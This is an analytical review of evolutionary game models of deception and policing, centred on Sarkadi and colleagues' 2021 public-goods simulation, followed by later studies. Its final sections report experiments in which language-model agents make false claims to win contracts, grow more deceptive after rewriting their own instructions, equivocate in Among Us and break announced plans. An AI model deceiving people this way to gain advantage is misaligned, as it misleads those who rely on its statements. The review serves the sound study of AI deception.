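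"The Evolution of Deception" describes deception at full skill as the "evolutionary stable strategy". A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better and spread. A population of deceivers doesn't meet this condition at any level of skill, because with no contributors the pool is empty and loners would invade. The weaker claim that deceivers had the largest average share at full skill may well be true.

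Raising the tax promoted peer-hybrids in PGG6 but deceivers in PGG2. Deceivers don't pay the tax, so a higher rate makes pretending to cooperate more attractive than cooperating. In PGG2, the revenue also goes to punishers who cannot catch deceivers.

A higher fine for deception reduced the number of deceivers in all four games with interrogation. It increased total cooperation only in the two games with hybrids, presumably because fining deceivers more heavily doesn't stop defectors from invading interrogators. Moderate increases were enough in PGG6, but in PGG5 cooperation began to improve only once the fine exceeded 800, a thousand times its normal value.

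In their discussion, Sarkadi and colleagues say PGG5 showed that centralised regulation works only at very high cost, "such as a very high tax for the regulatory institution to exist". But the parameter they raised above 800 is the penalty on deceivers, not a cost of running the institution. The enforcer's cost of punishing a deceiver is a separate parameter.

### Is decentralised policing better?

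The paper's main conclusion is that decentralised, case-by-case policing can restore cooperation where centralised policing cannot. The evidence is the contrast between PGG5 and PGG6, two hybrids that differ only in how they punish defectors. The comparison is therefore between a fixed cost and a cost per case, in a model where agents who avoid the fixed cost lose almost nothing.

Second-order punishment, which the 2021 model leaves out, would change that, just as it reversed the ranking in the model of Sigmund and colleagues. Suppose the pool-hybrids' fund also fined anyone who had not paid into it, at the usual rate of 0.7 per hybrid in the group. A lone cooperator among 99 pool-hybrids would then lose a further 2.8 and end up at −0.82, against the hybrids' 1.25. Deceivers who passed for cooperators would be fined too, unless they also faked a payment into the fund. By these payoffs, an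 established population of pool-hybrids could resist cooperators, defectors and ordinary deceivers. It would still earn less per head than a population of peer-hybrids, about 1.3 against 2.

Other research also suggests that the ranking depends on this rule. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012) describes an experiment in which people could choose between the two systems. It also notes that peer punishment is rare in modern societies; commuters, for example, hardly ever assault fare-dodgers. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (2022) summarises the experimental finding more narrowly, saying that most participants chose pool punishment if second-order free-riders were also punished. It also cites a model in which agents interact only with their neighbours, and pool punishment lasts only if second-order free-riders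 are punished. None of these studies includes deceivers, so they don't show that centralised policing would work against deception. But they make it hard to draw a general lesson about centralisation from a model without second-order punishment.

Sarkadi and colleagues compared payoffs between strategies and between games with standard tests, obtained p-values below 0.01 and concluded that the differences had not occurred by chance. The tests do rule out random noise in the simulation as the explanation. But with 1,000 runs and a typical standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of an average share is only about 0.3 points. More runs would shrink it further, so almost any real difference between two versions of the program can reach significance. The tests don't show whether the result would hold under a different tax, a different questioning cost or a corrected formula,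 which matters more for this model.

### The "tragedy of the digital commons"

Sarkadi and colleagues argue from PGG6 that, to avoid a tragedy of the digital commons, societies should reject centralised regulation of public knowledge and adopt systems in which members can investigate what others share. In practice, peer-hybrid policing would mean demoting, case by case, people who use shared knowledge without contributing and sources that turn out to be deceptive. They cite Facebook and Instagram as centrally regulated platforms on which deception emerges easily. They also discuss the European Union's plans for businesses to share data, and ask how to ensure that the data companies contribute is genuine.

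The paper's main positive examples are the drug market Silk Road and WT.Social, a social network founded by Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia. WT.Social grew out of WikiTribune, a news site where professional journalists and volunteers were supposed to work together. By Wales's account, WikiTribune failed to build a flourishing community. WT.Social runs on donations instead of advertising and encourages users themselves to remove material that breaks its standards.

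These examples illustrate decentralised policing but do not test it. The paper has no data comparing how much deception occurred on WT.Social and on a centrally moderated platform. WT.Social also lets users remove false material, whereas the simulated enforcers can only fine the agent responsible. Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge that finding real mechanisms that could act as the peer-hybrid remains a challenge. They add in a footnote that one might have hoped the media would fill this role, but that it has largely failed.

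Sarkadi and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They call the study a "proof of principle", say that they were not looking for the best way to organise a society, and note that methods other than punishment may suit some contexts better. They did not calibrate the model to data on how often people deceive one another, leaving that to future work. Their recommendation to avoid centralised systems is too strong given these caveats, especially since peer-hybrids failed to restore cooperation at the lower of the two imitation strengths.

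## Since 2021: theory of mind, networks and language-model agents

Later work by Sarkadi and co-authors added several things the 2021 model had left out, beginning with reasoning. Sarkadi (2023), in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, built an evolutionary game in which deceivers and investigators have different levels of theory of mind. Roughly, a first-level agent reasons about what another agent believes, and a second-level agent also reasons about what the other agent believes about it. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. Deceivers can respond by moving up a level, and investigators must then move up again to regain dominance, which is the arms race in the title.

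In 2021, Sarkadi and colleagues hoped that artificial investigators might match the skill of artificial deceivers, but if the 2023 result is right, matching that skill is not enough.

### Trust and rivalry

In *Self-governing hybrid societies and deception*, Sarkadi (2024) returned to public goods games to ask whether hybrid societies, in which humans and machines adapt to each other's behaviour, can withstand large-scale deceptive attacks. According to a later summary in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), cooperation recovers robustly only if agents allow for possible deception when deciding how far to trust strangers. Agents must make the mental effort to give up some of their presumption of honesty, which the 2021 agents had no way to do.

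Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, modelled lies, bullshit and deception in agent societies. According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception is evolutionarily stable only when agents want to do better than others, not when they care solely about their own payoffs. For example, if a lie lowers the liar's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 2, an agent that wants to be ahead would tell it, but an agent interested only in its own payoff would not.

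This is consistent with the 2021 results. In that simulation, deceivers spread among agents who cared only about their own payoffs, but loners then replaced the deceivers, so deception was not stable.

### Detecting a deeper reasoner

An investigator who cannot reason more deeply than the deceiver may still have a defence. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an agent's theory of mind can correctly model only agents that reason less deeply than the agent itself. An opponent that reasons more deeply can therefore predict how the agent will interpret each move and choose moves that mislead it.

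In their solution, the agent compares its opponent's behaviour with what its model predicts, and treats a large enough mismatch as a sign that it faces someone it cannot model. It then stops acting on its beliefs about that opponent and switches to a defensive policy, without having to work out what the deceiver is doing or why.

One test used a repeated ultimatum game, in which a sender proposes how to split some money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing, so a receiver who detects manipulation can threaten to make it unprofitable. The other used a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and only one of them knows which of two payoff tables applies. In both games, the mechanism reduced exploitation and made outcomes more equal.

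Song and colleagues argue that such defences work only against opponents who care about their own payoffs, since someone willing to lose money to hurt you is probably impossible to deter. This is a fair limit on threats, but it matters less in a zero-sum game, where a player can guarantee some minimum result whatever the opponent does, and so limit the damage without deterring anyone.

Alon and colleagues note that an oversensitive version of the mechanism would detect deception where there is none, and they suggest this as a model of suspicious or conspiratorial thinking. The overly sceptical listener in the 2019 model had a similar problem.

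Alon and colleagues cite the 2021 paper among studies of how deeper reasoners take advantage of shallower ones. This is a mistake, because none of the 2021 agents reason about other minds.

### Truth-tellers and investigators on a network

In the 2021 model, any agent could meet any other. Song and colleagues placed 900 agents on three kinds of network: a square lattice, where each agent has four neighbours; a scale-free network, where most agents have few links and a few hubs have many; and a fully connected population. Agents deceive, tell the truth or investigate. Investigators are also honest, but give up some of their payoff to check what others tell them.

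The game comes from Sarkadi and Lewis, and its payoffs measure one agent's advantage over the other. A deceiver gains 0.5 by fooling a truth-teller. An agent loses 0.25 by investigating and a variable amount by deceiving. The table gives the first agent's payoff in each pair, and the second agent's payoff is the same amount with the opposite sign.

| Pair | Deceiving costs 0.1 | Deceiving costs 0.4 | Deceiving costs 0.6 |
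|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver and truth-teller | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Deceiver and investigator | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Truth-teller and investigator | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

When the cost of deceiving is 0.1, deceivers beat everyone, including investigators who see through them, because deceiving has a lower cost than investigating. When it is 0.6, truth-tellers beat everyone. At 0.4, deceivers beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators and investigators beat deceivers, so the population cycles among the three. *When Less is More* (2025) describes similar cycles in a simpler game, where senders report a coin flip truthfully or falsely and receivers believe them or don't.

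Truth-tellers are second-order free-riders here, like the cooperators among the peer-hybrids in the 2021 model, but this model has no tax to compensate the investigators. It also has no common pool, so a population of truth-tellers earns no more than a population of deceivers. The model can therefore show which strategy spreads, but not how much deception harms a society.

Song and colleagues then fixed some randomly chosen agents as permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators. They call these AI agents, but they differ from the others only in never changing strategy. The rest mostly copied more successful agents, and the deception cost was 0.4. For each setting, the researchers averaged the final part of 20 long runs. The table gives the largest effect they report on each network; for the scale-free network, this is the peak at low numbers of fixed agents.

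| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Deceivers | Fixed investigators | Truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Adding permanent truth-tellers therefore increased deception among the other agents, while adding investigators increased honesty. Song and colleagues explain that deceivers can keep exploiting permanent truth-tellers, who never retaliate. The payoffs suggest another reason. Each permanent truth-teller adds 0.10 to a deceiver's payoff but subtracts 0.25 from an investigator's, which weakens the only agents who can beat deceivers.

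In the fully connected population, the payoffs determine the tipping points. A deceiver earns more than an investigator whenever truth-tellers make up over 30% of the population. If fixed truth-tellers alone reach that level, investigators die out and every agent free to choose ends up deceiving. A truth-teller earns more than a deceiver whenever investigators exceed 20% of the population. The reported peaks are at exactly 30% and 20%.

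Song and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the agents who were free to change strategy. They are probably shares of the whole population, because 70% and 80% are exactly what remains when 30% and 20% of the population are fixed. If so, the 85% on the lattice means that about 98% of the free agents were deceivers, and the 66% means that about 93% were truth-tellers.

The difference affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that adding more committed agents eventually weakens the response. In the fully connected population, the decline after the peak may only reflect the shrinking number of agents left to respond. Raising the share of investigators from 20% to 40% would then not make any agent less honest. The response in the scale-free network is harder to explain this way, since it peaks, falls and rises again. Hubs may be part of the reason. Agents add up their payoffs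 over all their links, so a successful hub gets a much higher total than its neighbours, and they readily copy it.

The effect of punishment is also unclear. The model has an "exposure penalty" for deceivers, and raising it moved the population away from truth-telling. But at a deception cost of 0.4, the formula makes the penalty reduce the deceiver's loss to an investigator, from 0.15 with no penalty to 0.03 at the highest setting shown. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a real fine would do.

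The case for investigators also assumes that they never miss a lie. If they missed some, and each missed lie hurt an investigator as much as it hurts a truth-teller, deceivers would beat investigators under the same payoffs once more than 30% of lies went undetected. In the main runs of the 2021 model, interrogators failed to catch a deceiver half the time.

Song and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as showing that decentralised investigation and punishment can help restore knowledge sharing. They leave out that this happened only at infinite imitation strength.

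### Language models bidding for contracts

In all these models, the researchers built in deception as a strategy. In experiments with large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, researchers instead give the agents a goal and record whether they deceive. *AI Deception*, a survey of this field by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines a system as deceptive if its signals lead someone to a belief that conflicts with the system's own, and the person's response to that belief benefits the system. This definition does not require an intention to mislead, so it is closer to the 2021 model than to the 2019 one.

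Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly claim to meet both conditions. Another model, GPT-4o, played both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with the facts. Its judgements of deception agreed well with those of human experts in a sample of 50 sessions.

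In the evolutionary part, a bidder goes through a session, reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions, and it does this once. The researchers tested six models that ranked near the top in October 2025. The table gives the results, in per cent, for instructions that did not mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Sessions with a false claim, before → after | Turns with a false claim, before → after |
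|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 → 48 | 94 → 98 | 64 → 78 |
| Grok-4 | 10 → 40 | 86 → 90 | 36 → 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4 → 36 | 90 → 96 | 54 → 70 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8 → 44 | 88 → 94 | 52 → 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4 → 20 | 84 → 92 | 40 → 60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2 → 32 | 88 → 92 | 44 → 56 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives self-improving agents towards deception. The models deceived more often afterwards, but they were already deceiving in most sessions at the start.

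The rise in contracts won is hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those from a separate test in which each bidder makes a single proposal and few bidders won. GPT-5 won 6% of contracts as one bidder and 4% as the other, so the client apparently rejected both in most sessions, although its instructions told it to pick a winner. In the longer debates between bidders, the two win rates always add up to 100%. If the client also picked a winner every time in the "after" sessions, an average bidder would win half the contracts, and GPT-5's 48% would be unremarkable. The last column also has a problem. When a bidder speaks only once, the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one, but the "before" figures differ widely.

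The researchers also steered some bidders towards honesty or deception, using three models and ten scenarios. Gemini won every contract when guided towards honesty. But honesty-guided bidders still made false claims in about 40% of turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided reflection. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although by their own definition it is a count of false claims. The experiment therefore mostly compares two ways of deceiving, rather than deception with honesty, which weakens the finding that deceptive strategies carried over better to new scenarios.

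Ying and colleagues do not cite the 2021 paper, but they also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", as that paper did for deceivers at full skill. The term is too strong in both cases. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, only one bidder revises its strategy, and only once, so the results cannot show whether a population of deceivers would resist honest newcomers.

### When agents can vote a suspect out

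The auditor in the bidding experiment only keeps records, so nobody acts on a lie. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied *Among Us*, a game in which the other players can respond to a lie. A few impostors secretly kill crewmates, and the survivors meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. The researchers ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2, a model from 2024.

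Of the utterances classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal statements, and only 2.2% were outright lies. Deceptive speech was more common in games with more ejections, but no form of it predicted who won. Crews did better when they ejected players, while the amount of talk made little difference.

The contrast with the bidding experiment is less sharp than it appears from these numbers. Ying and colleagues counted departures from a bidder's private facts, whereas Milkowski and Weninger used another language model to sort utterances by type. That model classed utterances by both crewmates and impostors as equivocation, so some of what it labelled deceptive may just be vague talk from a weaker model. Their experiment gives no strong evidence that the threat of ejection discouraged lying.

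### Lying with a reputation at stake

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that includes reputation, which the 2021 model left out. Twenty agents controlled by GPT-5-mini managed industry and armies that used up a shared environment. The agents could announce whom they planned to attack next, and the researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else.

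Agents' announcements were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. In most of the false announcements, the agent threatened an attack and then either did not attack or attacked a different target. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked, doing so in no more than about 2% of announcements. The totals probably overstate deliberate deception, because they also include cases where an agent changed plans between turns.

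In some runs, the agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been. The overall rate of lying stayed about the same, but fewer agents broke promises of peace. The share of the environment left at the end also rose, from 40% to 54% when agents had no permission to lie and from 46% to 61% when they did. So knowing who had lied seems to have helped the group without making its members much more honest, a possibility that the 2021 model could not represent.

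### What carries over from the 2021 model

The bidding experiment is the closest of the three to the 2021 simulation. In both, agents change their behaviour in response to success, and deception becomes more common when it benefits the deceiver and nobody punishes it. The experiment most resembles PGG2, the game in the simulation in which no one could catch deceivers.

The 2021 agents changed by copying one another's ready-made strategies. A language-model bidder instead writes a new strategy after reflecting on its own session, and can mix true and false claims freely. Other bidders do not adopt that strategy. The *Among Us* players and the agents in the environmental game do not copy successful rivals either.

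None of the three experiments therefore tests the 2021 paper's claims about policing, which depend on enforcers getting high enough payoffs for others to copy them. A closer test would let language-model agents copy one another and give up some of their payoff to investigate suspected liars. Bhandary and colleagues propose future work on the copying, in which agents would revise their behaviour according to how well their neighbours' strategies have done.
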